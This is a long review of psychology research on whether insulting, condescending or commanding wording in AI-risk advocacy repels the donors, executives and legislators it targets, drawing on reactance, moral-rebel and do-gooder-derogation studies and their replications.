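# Does Status-Threatening Framing of AI Risk Repel the Donors and Leaders It Targets?

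## What a status-threatening message is, and how it could repel

People who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe spend much of their effort on a small audience. They ask philanthropists for money, executives of AI companies for tests and delays, and legislators for rules. Sometimes they add that their audience has been slow to see the danger, or keeps quiet because AI is making it rich. Such remarks are examples of *status-threatening framing*, which is wording that lowers the standing of the people it addresses.

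A status-threatening message takes two forms. A *ranking message* places its audience below other people in insight, courage, generosity or virtue. A *motive-impugning message* explains the audience's conduct by greed, vanity, cowardice or malice. Advocates often combine the two, but they can use either alone. Saying that a donor "hasn't understood yet" ranks her low in insight without questioning her honesty. If an advocate says instead that she is "protecting her AI shares", the criticism is of her motives, and she may understand the danger very well.

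Some advocates suspect that status-threatening wording drives away the people they most need. Common experience supports this suspicion, but it also supports the opposite one, since people sometimes respond to an insult by trying to disprove it.

### One appeal, written four ways

Suppose a research group writes to a philanthropist who has never funded work on AI. The plain version of its letter might run:

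> Within ten years AI systems could become capable enough to kill most people, and nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe. We are twelve researchers who test new models for dangerous abilities. A grant of $2 million would pay for two years of this work.

The ranking version keeps all of that and adds: "The handful of donors with the insight to see this coming have already given. Most of your peers, and so far you, have not understood it." The motive-impugning version instead adds: "You have known about this for years. You stay out of it because your AI shares are doing well and you enjoy the founders' dinners." The commanding version adds: "You must make this grant, and you must make it this month. You have no other option."

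The plain letter is already alarming because it explicitly states that most people could die. A reader may find that terrifying or absurd, but it doesn't lower the reader's status. Evidence about how people react to frightening messages therefore doesn't show how they react to insulting ones.

The commanding letter threatens the reader's freedom to choose. In their theory of politeness, the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson distinguished similarly between the wish for other people's approval and the wish to act without interference. An order can interfere with someone's freedom to act without expressing disapproval. It can even imply a compliment, since people tend to give urgent orders to those they think can carry them out.

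A threat of a real penalty is also different from a status threat. If the group tells an AI executive that it will sue unless the company tests its next model, the executive may comply to avoid the lawsuit without feeling belittled, and that compliance would not be evidence that belittling works. Real campaigns mix the two. For example, a published table that ranks a company last for safety lowers its standing and may also drive away recruits.

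### Ranking in practice

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for some two decades, posted a list of "obvious" reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The first reasons were that nuclear weapons are not smarter than humanity and do not copy or improve themselves. One reader, who had a doctorate in cognitive psychology and shared the worry about AI, admired the argument at first, but then took the word "obvious" to imply that anyone who disagreed was a moron. Another participant in the discussion did not read it that way, and wondered how anyone could rebut an argument if calling the reasons obvious counted as abuse.

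Whether a message ranks people therefore depends partly on how the reader takes it. The word is mild, and a writer could use it without thinking about the audience's intelligence. An experimenter studying ranking messages has to ask readers whether they felt looked down on, because inspecting the text can't settle it. The complaint also came from an ally worried about how outsiders would take the list, so it is only a prediction of how sceptics would react.

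The second example is less ambiguous. In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay on the coming of AGI, former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote that "perhaps a few hundred people" had "situational awareness", and that most of them worked at AI labs or lived in San Francisco. He counted himself among them. Everyone is talking about AI, he added, but "few have the faintest glimmer of what is about to hit them". He allowed that the few hundred might be wrong. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy...*, renders the "glimmer" phrase as "not the faintest glimmer" and applies it to the rest of the world, which is harsher than the original. Even the original drew a complaint from one sceptic of near-term AGI, who said it turned everyone else into a sleeping mass whose objections needed no answer.

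Yet many powerful readers were not put off. Tech founders and investors passed the essay around, as did national security officials, Goldman reports. Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund alongside it, with seed money from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. (It has since had a very bad month: Fortune (2026) reported a loss of 67% in July 2026, which still left it 80% up on the year.)

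This is a counter-example, though a weak one, to the idea that ranking always repels rich and influential people. Patrick Collison had reportedly met Aschenbrenner in 2021, and Friedman reportedly got in touch after reading a blog post in 2023, so the essay was not either man's first contact with him. The essay also offered readers a chance to make money, which a grant request does not. And it left open who belonged to the few hundred, so anyone who read on and agreed could feel promoted into the group. The letter does not leave its reader that option, because it names "so far you".

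### Why such a message might repel

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms that bear on the question, and they do not all point at the same kind of message.

*Reactance* is the anger and counter-arguing that arise when people feel their freedom to choose is under threat. According to Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, it can cause a "boomerang effect", in which people do less of what a message urges even when the advice serves their own interest. A donor who felt this way would fund another cause to show that the choice was hers. An executive would defend the company's right to set its own release dates, and a legislator would make a show of independence from lobbyists. The theory fits the commanding letter best. It applies to the two insulting letters only to the extent that the reader feels pressured by the insult, so experiments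 that provoke reactance with *freedom-threatening language* (commands and absolutes such as "you must") should be interpreted with caution.

*Self-affirmation* means reflecting on a valued part of oneself. According to the psychologist Claude Steele's theory, people need to see themselves as good and capable, and they read threatening evidence defensively to protect that view. If accepting AI risk would mean admitting to ten years of misjudged giving, a donor has a motive to find the risk implausible. Under this theory, she should read the same evidence more fairly after thinking about what her giving has achieved. The same should be true of an executive who first thinks about the company's engineering, or a legislator who first thinks about a record on consumer protection.

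*Moral licensing* is the claim that doing something good, or getting credit for it, makes people freer to act less well afterwards. If so, praising donors and leaders instead of insulting them could backfire. A donor thanked for being far-sighted might feel she has done her share. An executive might treat a signed safety pledge as an excuse for a rushed release, and a legislator who sponsored one AI bill might skip the difficult vote on the next.

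*Do-gooder derogation* is putting people down because their moral conduct feels like a criticism of one's own. Messengers can provoke it without saying anything insulting. An executive who took an industry salary, for example, may feel accused by a researcher who turned one down to work on safety. The executive might call such people zealots, a donor might find them sanctimonious, and a legislator might remark that they have never had to win an election. All three may do this without changing their views on AI.

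### Why it might work instead

People who value their standing could also comply to repair it. Kaplan and Krueger (1999), in *Compliance After Threat*, describe Steele's classic 1975 demonstration. A caller posing as a pollster telephoned housewives and told some of them that their community knew them to be unconcerned with helping others. Two days later a different caller asked for help with a project for needy families. After the insult 93% agreed, compared with 65% after flattery and 46% after a neutral call. An insult about careless driving worked as well as the one about helping. Kaplan and Krueger got a similar result with university students. After reading a bogus report that called them self-absorbed and socially inept, 60% volunteered for a food drive, compared with 28% without it.

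These experiments should reassure advocates only a little, because the favours were small (the second was an hour of labelling fliers) and the requests came from someone other than the person who had delivered the insult. On Steele's account, people can also repair their self-image through any act that confirms something they value at least as much as what was attacked. A philanthropist stung by a letter about AI could restore hers by giving to a hospital, or to a rival AI safety group that had been polite. An executive could announce an ethics board, and a legislator could hold a hearing and take no further action.

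### Four outcomes

The philanthropist who funds the polite rival has been repelled in one sense and won over in another. Describing a message's effect therefore requires asking what she thinks of the messenger, what she believes about AI risk, what she does, and whether she refuses further dealings with the people who wrote to her.

Fransen and colleagues draw a similar distinction between ways of resisting persuasion. People can contest a message's source, contest its content, or avoid the message altogether. Contesting the source takes less effort, because a reader who decides that the author is arrogant need not work through the arguments. We would therefore expect the messenger's reputation to suffer before belief in the claim does. Damage to that reputation may be a poor guide to whether readers also reject the claim or avoid the message.

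Both real examples show the gap. The reader who bristled at "obvious" still thought the list was a good argument and still feared AI. In Aschenbrenner's case, a former OpenAI governance researcher told Goldman that some people who worry about human extinction "quite dislike Leopold now". They felt he had turned their case for caution into a sales pitch. Others in the same field agreed with most of his predictions and were glad they reached a wider audience. Yet his ranking would, if anything, have placed the people who resented him near the top.

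Ending the relationship is the hardest outcome to study, because a stranger in a one-hour experiment has no relationship to end. In practice, a foundation that renews its grants every year can stop answering. For an organisation with a handful of large donors, this outcome may matter more than any other. A fall in a donor's opinion could lead to it next year, even if it has no immediate effect.

### Effect sizes, and the group that saw no message

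Researchers usually report how large an effect is as *d* or *r*. Suppose 100 donors read the plain letter and another 100 read the ranking letter, and each then rates from 0 to 10 how likely a grant is. The plain group averages 6 and the ranking group 5. Within each group the ratings have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 2. Then *d* is the gap divided by the spread: (6 − 5) / 2 = 0.5. The correlation *r* measures how strongly two things go together, from −1 through 0 to 1. For two groups of equal size it follows from *d*:

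r = d / √(d² + 4) = 0.5 / √4.25 ≈ 0.24

Both descriptions are of the same result, and the two groups' ratings can still overlap a lot. If ratings follow a bell curve and we pick one donor at random from each group, the donor who read the plain letter gives the higher rating about 64 times in 100.

A message *backfires* when it leaves its target further from the requested belief or action than no message would. This example can't show whether the ranking letter backfired, because everyone received a letter. If a third group had received nothing and averaged 4, the ranking letter would have helped, but less than the plain one. If that group had averaged 5.5, the ranking letter would have done harm. The difference between the two letters would be the same in both cases. An advocate choosing between two drafts needs only that difference, but it doesn't show whether sending the insulting draft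 is worse than sending nothing.

Steele's telephone calls illustrate the same point with real people. Agreement was 65% after flattery, 19 percentage points higher than after a neutral call. But it was 93% after an insult, so if Steele had compared only those two, flattery would have looked like a failure. A neutral call still takes up people's time, so it isn't quite the same as no call, but it is close to the right baseline.

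Even with a proper baseline, researchers can find a backfire by accident. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeats a 2017 experiment by Pluviano and colleagues, who reported that correcting myths about vaccines made matters worse. The new version kept a group that saw no correction. It questioned participants before the correction, as well as just after it and a week later as in the original. It also measured each outcome with several questions, because single questions are unreliable and have produced apparent backfires before. The backfire did not appear. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* raises another possibility, that participants guess what a study is about and answer accordingly. Researchers should check for the same problems before claiming that insults drive donors away from AI safety.

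### Attitudes and actions

Much persuasion research measures only opinions, because they are easier to measure than donations. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition, on subjects ranging from child poverty to nuclear disarmament. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling. Participants could then sign with their own name and email address and direct small sums to the organisation behind the petition.

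Hackenburg and colleagues found that the conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, and raised donations too. But the versions that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

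Eight data points, or even 15, are very few for a correlation. By the usual approximation, the second result is consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so these figures provide no evidence of a link but cannot rule one out. They also concern signatures, not donations. The underlying results are more persuasive. Supplying facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing attitudes but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points against 23.7 for a strategy that could draw on all the others. Attitudes also moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the gain in signing came mainly from people who already had.

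None of the eight strategies tried to lower a participant's standing, and one did the reverse by casting the participant as someone who acts on their values. Signing a petition is also very different from making a $2 million grant or delaying a product. Still, the result is a reason not to infer what people will do from how they react to a message. If readers in an experiment resent a ranking message, or find it less convincing, the experiment has measured their opinion of the messenger and their beliefs, and nobody can reliably predict grants, release dates or votes from those. If the pattern among existing supporters holds for donors, the most important people to study are those who already accept that AI is dangerous but have not yet given, because a good message can most readily move them to act and a bad one could presumably most readily deter them.

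## Experiments on commanding and condescending language

Commanding language has been studied far more than the styles of the other two unpleasant letters to the philanthropist. For two decades, communication researchers have compared how people react to the same advice, usually about health, when it is written as an order and as a suggestion. These experiments give a fairly good idea of how much worse people react to an order. There are fewer experiments on condescension, and the largest one discussed here mixes it with commands.

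### How to tell that someone is reacting

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966. In 1981, he and Sharon Brehm still wrote that nobody could measure reactance directly. According to Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, this encouraged researchers to blame reactance when a message failed, without having observed any. An advocate who blames a donor's silence on the tone of an email also assumes reactance without having observed it.

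*On the Nature of Reactance and Its Role in Persuasive Health Communication* (Dillard and Shen, 2005) reports two parallel studies, one with messages urging people to floss and the other with messages urging students to drink less. Some participants read a version that strongly threatened their freedom to choose, and others read a milder one.

Participants then rated statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me", which measured whether they felt their freedom was threatened. They also rated, from 0 to 4, how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message had made them. Finally, they wrote down what went through their minds while reading. Assistants divided these notes into single thoughts, removed expressions of feeling and anything irrelevant to the message, and sorted the rest into supportive, neutral and negative. The number of negative thoughts measured counter-arguing.

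Dillard and Shen compared four accounts of how these measures fit together. Reactance might be only anger, only counter-arguing, both with each reducing persuasion separately, or both so entangled that they work as one thing. The last account fitted best on both topics, and anger and negative thoughts contributed about equally. The combined measure also accounted for the whole effect of the threat on attitudes and intentions. Many later studies, on subjects from organ donation to cigarette labels, had similar results. Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025), in *Pushing Reactance Theory*, also found strong support for the sequence (a sense of threat, then reactance) in an online experiment with 955 people. It tested advice from one person to another, which is closer to a personal letter than a leaflet on flossing is.

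The anger scale and the list of thoughts don't show why a reader is annoyed, which limits their use for studying insults. Reynolds-Tylus gives bad grammar and ugly fonts as other possible causes, which is why later researchers check that a sense of threat came first. A philanthropist who reads that she cares only about her AI shares may well be furious and think of several objections while still feeling free to refuse. An experimenter who left out the questions about freedom would record her anger as reactance.

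### From an order to a changed mind

Two recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, cover this research. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, combined 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants, and found every link that the theory predicts. Commanding language was associated with a sense of threat, the sense of threat was associated with anger and negative thoughts, and these were associated with less persuasion. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reports that the last link was consistent but relatively weak.

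In the same analysis, high-threat messages used "must" and "have to", exclamation marks, sweeping assertions and statements that the reader had no choice, while low-threat messages used "could" or "consider". The number of threatening features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted. Results varied widely between studies, partly with participants' age and gender and the type of sample.

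Some of the variation may come from muddled wording. Kalny and Walter (2024), in *Tipping the Scales of Psychological Reactance*, point out that experimenters often confuse orders with expressions of certainty. "You must stop" is an order, while "this will certainly kill people" is a claim about the world. If a message contains both, experimenters can't tell which one annoyed people. The distinction matters to advocates who warn about AI because they often sound certain without giving orders.

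In *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), Jingyuan Shi and Zixi Li of Hong Kong Baptist University pooled 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. Compared with milder wording, freedom-threatening language raised anger (r = 0.21), negative thoughts (r = 0.17) and reactance overall (r = 0.20). Whether a message stressed the benefits of acting or the harms of not acting made no detectable difference to reactance (r = −0.02). That is mildly reassuring for people whose message is bad news, though the estimate uses only 12 effect sizes.

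To express the overall effect as a difference between two groups of readers, we can turn round the formula from the previous section:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.40 / √0.96 ≈ 0.41

A randomly chosen reader of the order shows more reactance than a randomly chosen reader of the suggestion about 61% of the time. This difference is real, but it measures irritation, and an advocate needs to know how much that irritation worsens readers' answers.

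For that link, Shi and Li report a correlation with persuasion of −0.23 for anger and −0.18 for negative thoughts. If reactance carries the whole effect of the wording, as it did in Dillard and Shen's studies, we can estimate the effect on persuasion by multiplying along the chain:

- through anger: 0.21 × (−0.23) ≈ −0.05
- through negative thoughts: 0.17 × (−0.18) ≈ −0.03

Adding the two gives −0.08. This counts some annoyance twice, because angry readers are usually also the ones arguing back, so the true value is probably between −0.05 and −0.08, or roughly −0.10 to −0.16 as a value of *d*. In the earlier example, an order would lower the plain letter's average rating from 6 out of 10 to about 5.8 or 5.7.

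This estimate is rough and could be too high or too low. Experimenters randomize only the wording, not how angry people get. Someone who already dislikes a piece of advice will probably be both angrier about it and harder to persuade, which would make the second link look stronger than it is. The calculation also leaves out any effect that doesn't operate through reactance. Forceful wording might persuade some people by conveying urgency, or put off others who aren't angry by making the writer look unhinged.

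Choices of wording usually have small effects on persuasiveness. Across 1,149 experiments on 30 such choices, including humour, metaphor and reminding readers that they are free to refuse, the median of the average differences in persuasiveness was about r = 0.10. For 28 of the 30, the version that did better on average could plausibly do worse in a new study. These figures compare one version of a message with another, so they don't show that messages themselves have little effect. But researchers have rarely found that a change of tone brings a large and reliable improvement.

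### Does an order do worse than silence?

These findings all compare orders with suggestions. Hong Kong Baptist University goes further in *Ditch the directives*, its public summary of Shi and Li's work, claiming that forceful language drives audiences "to do the exact opposite" of what a message asks. The correlations above can't establish that, because both groups of readers received a message.

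There is some evidence of a true backfire. In a University of Maryland dissertation that included control groups, Bessarabova found that a strong threat to freedom moved attitudes and intentions away from the position the message advocated. She measured them immediately, after one minute or after two, so her study can't show whether the change would have lasted until the next day or until a foundation's next board meeting.

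A larger body of evidence suggests that a message can annoy part of its audience and still help on balance. Some researchers had worried that telling conservatives about the scientific consensus on climate change would provoke reactance. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) pooled 20 experiments, with 19,200 participants, that compared such messages with a control condition. The average effect on attitudes was small but positive. A consensus message contains no command, so this result applies more to unwelcome information than to commanding language. It still counts against the idea that any sign of reactance means a message has done harm.

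### Talking down to people

The best test of condescension used Dutch advice about soft drinks. In *Receptive to an authoritative voice?*, van Meurs, Oude Groeniger and colleagues (2022) randomly gave 1,947 adults one of three texts. The first stated plain facts about healthy and unhealthy drinks. The second added references to the official bodies behind those facts. The third presented the facts and references in patronizing language, which was pedantic and bossy and implied that sensible people already behave properly. The researchers modelled this language on real campaigns, which contain lines such as "It would be smart to eat more fruit", and exaggerated it slightly.

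The participants came from a panel drawn at random from the Dutch population register, so they were far more representative than the students in most reactance experiments. The table shows the average score of the people who read plain facts, and how much the average differed among readers of each of the other two texts. All scales run from 1 to 7, and higher scores are worse for the campaign. An asterisk marks a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

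| Measure | Plain facts | With official sources | With official sources and patronizing language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt threat to freedom | 2.26 | −0.02 | +0.14* |
| Anger and negative thoughts | 2.45 | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Opposition to cutting down on sugary drinks | 1.98 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| Intention not to cut down | 3.55 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Feeling unlike the people behind the message | 3.53 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
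| Low regard for those people | 3.26 | −0.19* | −0.19* |
| Opposition to such campaigns in general | 1.97 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Patronizing language made people feel slightly more pressured, but it had no detectable effect on their anger, their attitudes to sugary drinks or what they planned to do. Readers thought better of the source when the text mentioned official bodies, even if the tone was patronizing. This is surprising because we would expect condescension to damage the source's reputation before anything else.

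The result differs somewhat by education. Among people with higher vocational or university education, the patronizing text raised reactance by 0.22 points and opposition to cutting down by 0.20 points. Among everyone else, it changed each by no more than a few hundredths of a point. Van Meurs and colleagues had predicted that less-educated readers would object most, because they more often feel that institutions look down on them. Donors, executives and ministers mostly belong to the more-educated group, so this is the study's most relevant finding for them.

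It is also one of the less certain findings, because the researchers tested 14 such differences between educational groups and these two only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even if both are real, the more-educated readers who saw the patronizing text still strongly favoured drinking less sugar, at about 2 on a scale where 7 is total opposition. Their plans didn't change, and they too rated the source more highly than people who read plain facts did.

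This is also hard to treat as a test of status threat because none of the seven measures asked readers whether they felt looked down on. The text was both bossy and condescending, and the only measure it clearly raised across the whole sample was the sense of being pushed, as bossiness would be expected to do. Readers told that "everyone should know this" may take it as a figure of speech, but that would be harder for the philanthropist whose letter says that she, unlike a handful of others, has not understood.

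*Antecedents of reactance to a UV exposure intervention* (2005), an Iowa State University thesis, tested criticism of people's past behaviour and threats to their freedom as separate possible causes of reactance to advice about tanning. The results gave mild support to both, but less to criticism. According to the thesis, the criticism may have needed to be more noticeable, which could explain the weaker result. This is only one thesis, but it tests the relevant distinction, which the much larger literature on orders mostly doesn't.

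### High-status messengers and looming faces

A message could also lower its audience's status through who delivers it, since even polite advice from an eminent person might imply that the listener ranks lower. Hachaturyan, Adam and colleagues tested this with 4,013 British adults in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* (2021). Three groups watched the same short cartoon about cutting down on sugar, narrated for one group by a child, for another by the child's mother and for the third by the family doctor. A fourth group watched a cartoon about sunscreen, and a fifth watched one about earthquakes that gave no health advice.

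The researchers expected the child to provoke the least reactance. On a scale from 1 to 5, average reactance was 1.99 with the child, 2.03 with the mother and 1.95 with the doctor, differences that could be due to chance. Viewers found the mother slightly more threatening to their freedom than the doctor (2.34 against 2.20). They also rated the doctor as a little more reliable and expert, so high standing did not hurt the messenger in this experiment.

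The film's subject affected reactance much more than its narrator did. Reactance averaged 1.56 for the earthquake film and 1.76 for the sunscreen film, so health advice provoked some reactance, and advice about sugar provoked more. Hachaturyan and colleagues suspect that viewers found it manipulative when the girl's father died after years of drinking sugary drinks. But a score of 2 on this scale means "disagree", so the typical viewer denied being annoyed.

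People who watched the sugar films also endorsed their message more strongly than people who watched the earthquake film endorsed theirs (about 4.2 against 3.8). This comparison can't show whether the sugar films persuaded people despite provoking reactance, or backfired, because the two groups were rating different things. The questions asked whether viewers agreed with "what the message recommends", and a film about the causes of earthquakes doesn't recommend cutting down on sugar.

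Pictures can put a viewer in a lower position more directly. Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues (2025), in *When Visual Communication Backfires*, showed Swiss participants advertisements urging them to take public transport instead of driving. One pair used identical words but showed a man either at eye level or from below, so that he loomed over the viewer. Another pair showed either a clean train alone or the train marked with a tick beside smoke-emitting cars marked with a cross. In the last pair, the same man looked either angry or happy.

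Each of the 240 participants in the first experiment saw all six pictures. On a scale from 1 to 5, the looming angle raised the felt threat to freedom by 0.25 points, the angry face by 0.55 and the tick and cross by 0.77. The more threatened people felt, the more reactance they showed, and the more reactance they showed, the less persuasive they found the advertisement. Seeing both versions of each pair could have helped participants guess what the researchers expected, so in a second experiment each of the 259 participants saw only the threatening or only the mild version of each feature. Across the two experiments, all three features were associated with more threat, more reactance and less persuasion.

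The looming angle is the closest of these to a status threat, and it had the smallest effect, a rise of 0.25 points, or about 0.19 standard deviations. Even with the strongest links that Bünzli and colleagues estimated between threat, reactance and persuasion, that rise would lower the advertisement's rated persuasiveness by only about 0.05 standard deviations. The rating measures how convincing people thought the advertisement was, which is only an indirect measure of whether it convinced them.

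In the first experiment, viewers' politics affected how threatened they felt more than the type of picture did. Conservatives felt 0.74 points more threatened than liberals, and the gap was about the same for mild and threatening pictures. This probably matters for anyone who advises legislators on AI, because some legislators may resent being lobbied at all, and gentler wording would not remove that resentment.

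### From students and soft drinks to billionaires and ministers

None of these experiments involved a billionaire, a minister or the head of an AI company. Several differences affect whether the results apply to such people, some making it more likely and others less likely.

According to the theory, people react more strongly the more they value the freedom under threat. The freedom to decide where the money goes may matter a great deal to a philanthropist who earned a fortune and chose every cause personally, whereas a student asked to floss has little at stake. This suggests that telling such a philanthropist "you must make this grant" would provoke more reactance than the averages above, but nobody has measured how much more. The effect on ministers is less clear, because they hear demands from voters, colleagues and newspapers every day and may regard them as part of the job.

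Hong Kong Baptist University reports that reactance was stronger when messages concerned repeated behavior, and stronger in plain text than in richer forms such as video. A letter requesting a grant should therefore provoke less reactance because a grant is usually a single decision, but more because the letter is plain text. Pavey, Churchill and Sparks (2021), in *Proscriptive Injunctions Can Elicit Greater Reactance and Lower Legitimacy Perceptions*, propose that telling people not to do something provokes more reactance than telling them to do something. If so, an AI company's leaders should resent "do not release this model" more than "test this model first", even if both would cause the same delay.

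The gap is bigger for donors, because Ma and colleagues deliberately left out studies of behaviour that benefits other people, such as organ donation, where the motives might differ. Giving money to reduce the risk of a catastrophe is that kind of behaviour. Someone who ignores an order to drink less is defending a pleasure, but someone who ignores an order to give has to think of herself as having refused a good cause. That might make her comply, or it might make her angrier at whoever gave the order.

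These experiments can't show whether an annoyed donor would break off contact. Their averages are also less useful to an organisation with five donors than to a public health agency with five million readers. If an order lowers average support by a tenth of a standard deviation, everyone might be slightly less supportive, or most people might not mind while a few are furious. The agency could accept either result, but the organisation might lose one of its five donors because of a single letter.

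The orders in these experiments reliably irritated people and probably persuaded them slightly less. That is a modest reason for someone writing to a philanthropist to replace "you must make this grant" with "would you consider it?". The same numbers can't be applied to the letters that rank people or impugn their motives, because no experiment described here told participants that wiser people had already seen the point, or that greed explained their conduct. People can also feel criticised without being given an order, as when they resent someone who has behaved better than they have.

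## Experiments on feeling morally judged, and on reassurance beforehand

An executive may feel accused by a researcher who turned down an industry salary, even though nobody has criticized him. The Stanford psychologist Benoît Monin (2007) argued that people who behave well often lead others to imagine such criticism. In one of his examples, hearing that a friend spends her evenings volunteering at a soup kitchen can make someone ask whether volunteering is the right thing to do and, if so, why he never does it.

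According to Monin, people defend themselves by suspecting the do-gooder's motives, treating the good deed as trivial, or rejecting the person outright. The executive might decide that the researcher wanted attention, that turning down the money was no great sacrifice, or that the researcher is unbearable.

### People who went along, and someone who refused

In *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008) got people to do something dubious and then showed them someone who had refused. In the first of four experiments, participants agreed to make a speech against their own beliefs. They then rated another supposed participant, who had either made the speech too or declined on principle. A second group, who had not made a speech, rated the same two characters.

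The other three experiments used a detective game, which Reinhart (2017) describes in *Resenting moral rebels*. Participants chose the likeliest burglar from three photographs with descriptions. Two suspects were white. The descriptions pointed to the third, Steven Jones, a Black man with a criminal record and no alibi. Participants then saw a form that another participant had supposedly filled in. In one version, this person had also accused Jones. In the other, the person had written "I refuse to make a choice here" and called it offensive to make a Black man the obvious suspect.

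The table shows the results as effect sizes (*d*) from *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*, a critical review of the paper. The third column shows how much more people who had gone along liked the obedient person than the rebel.

| Experiment | People analysed | Preference for the obedient person among those who had gone along | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Speech | 60 | 1.19 | Preferred the rebel (0.72) |
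| 2. Detective game | 49 | 0.71 (could be chance) | Leaned towards the rebel (0.53, could be chance) |
| 3. Detective game, men only | 117 | 0.61 | No clear preference |
| 4. Detective game with self-affirmation | 67 | 0.96 | None |

These effects are large. By comparison, the difference in reactance between people who read orders and people who read suggestions was only about 0.41. But most of the groups had between 12 and 30 people, and small groups produce erratic estimates.

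The third experiment also asked participants how they expected the rebel to see them. Those who had accused Jones disliked the rebel largely to the extent that they expected the rebel to dislike them. This fits the idea of imagined reproach, but participants answered these questions after rating the rebel. People who have just rated someone harshly may assume that person dislikes them too.

In the fourth experiment, after accusing Jones and before meeting the rebel, some participants spent eight minutes writing about a time when they had lived up to something they valued. The others listed what they had eaten in the past two days. The people who had written about a value rated the rebel about as highly as other participants rated the obedient person. Monin and colleagues concluded that people resent rebels when they feel the rebels threaten their good opinion of themselves, and that self-affirmation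 can remove the threat.

A researcher who resigns from an AI company over safety may annoy the colleagues who stayed but impress a legislator who, like the observers, never had to make the choice. The same legislator might react like the colleagues if she had voted down a safety bill the previous year. Later experiments from Monin's group separated the rebel's principled stand from the refusal itself, and both seemed to contribute to the dislike. If so, an advocate who has himself refused to go along can't avoid resentment merely by keeping quiet about his principles.

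### One replication, listed twice

The Reproducibility Project, a collaboration that repeated 100 published psychology studies, included the rebels paper. According to *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), the effects in the repeated studies were on average about half the size of the originals. The project's records, hosted on R-universe, show that Taylor Holubar and Michael Frank of Stanford repeated only the rebels paper's fourth experiment. They recruited people online, and 75 remained after exclusions. Of these, 20 saw the obedient person's form, 28 saw the rebel's, and 27 saw the rebel's after reflecting on a value.

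The ratings of the three groups did not differ reliably (*p* = 0.15), and the project recorded the replication as a failure. But people who had not self-affirmed still rated the obedient person higher than the rebel, at an average of 0.98 against 0.27. This difference is in the same direction as before, with a *d* of about 0.46. Only 48 people were in that comparison, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from just below zero to about 1. The result is therefore consistent with both no dislike and dislike as strong as Monin and colleagues reported.

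Monin objected that nobody had consulted him, although he and Holubar were both at Stanford. He also objected that a short online question had replaced the eight-minute essay. The second objection is fair for the self-affirmation group, since a brief prompt may not affirm anybody. But the shorter task doesn't explain why the effect also shrank among people who had only listed their meals. Moving the experiment online might explain that.

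*Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)* criticises both the original research and Holubar and Frank's replication. The original *p*-values cluster suspiciously close to the usual threshold for significance, which suggests that the researchers may have analysed their data flexibly until the results were significant. Holubar and Frank planned their sample around the unusually large effect in the fourth experiment, so they had too few people to detect a more ordinary one. The reviewer would not be surprised if a new study with 50 people in each group found the effect.

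FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failed replications of the paper. The second comes from *Eleven years of student replication projects...* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023), which collected 176 replications from a class that Frank taught at Stanford from 2011 onwards. Boyce and colleagues mention that four of the class projects were also part of the Reproducibility Project. Holubar and Frank finished their replication in March 2012, so the two failures are probably the same experiment.

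Students' replications in that class succeeded about half the time, and less often if the study was in social psychology, used a single scenario, compared separate groups of people or was moved online from a laboratory. The rebels study had all four features, which makes its failure to replicate less surprising. That is no reason to trust the original more, because some of the same features also make a first result unreliable.

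People who have gone along with something dubious are probably somewhat less fond of someone who refused, though the difference is probably smaller than the original figures suggest. The evidence that self-affirmation removes this dislike is much weaker. It comes from one experiment with 67 people, and the only known attempt to repeat it found no clear benefit.

### What meat-eaters think vegetarians think

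Accusing a man of burglary because he seems the obvious suspect could make people uneasy even if nobody else refused to do it. Minson and Monin (2012) wanted to study people who were comfortable with their own conduct, so in *Do-Gooder Derogation* they studied meat-eaters. Most of them had eaten meat since childhood without worrying about it, much as most rich people have never worried about not funding AI safety.

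In the first study, 47 students who ate meat wrote down three words that came to mind about vegetarians, and 47% of them gave at least one negative word. Nearly all the negative words were about character, such as "preachy", "self-righteous" and "uptight", rather than about looking weak or thin. On average the students considered vegetarians slightly more moral than meat-eaters, but they expected vegetarians to see a moral gap about nine times as large. The larger the gap a student expected vegetarians to see, the more negative the student's words (r = −0.52).

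The second study tested whether the expectation causes the dislike. Minson and Monin gave 255 meat-eating students the same questions in one of two orders. One group first answered four questions about morality, including how moral vegetarians would think they were, and then rated vegetarians on traits such as kindness and intelligence. The other group rated vegetarians first. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores are worse, students who first thought about being judged gave vegetarians an average rating of 3.79, compared with 3.62 in the other group.

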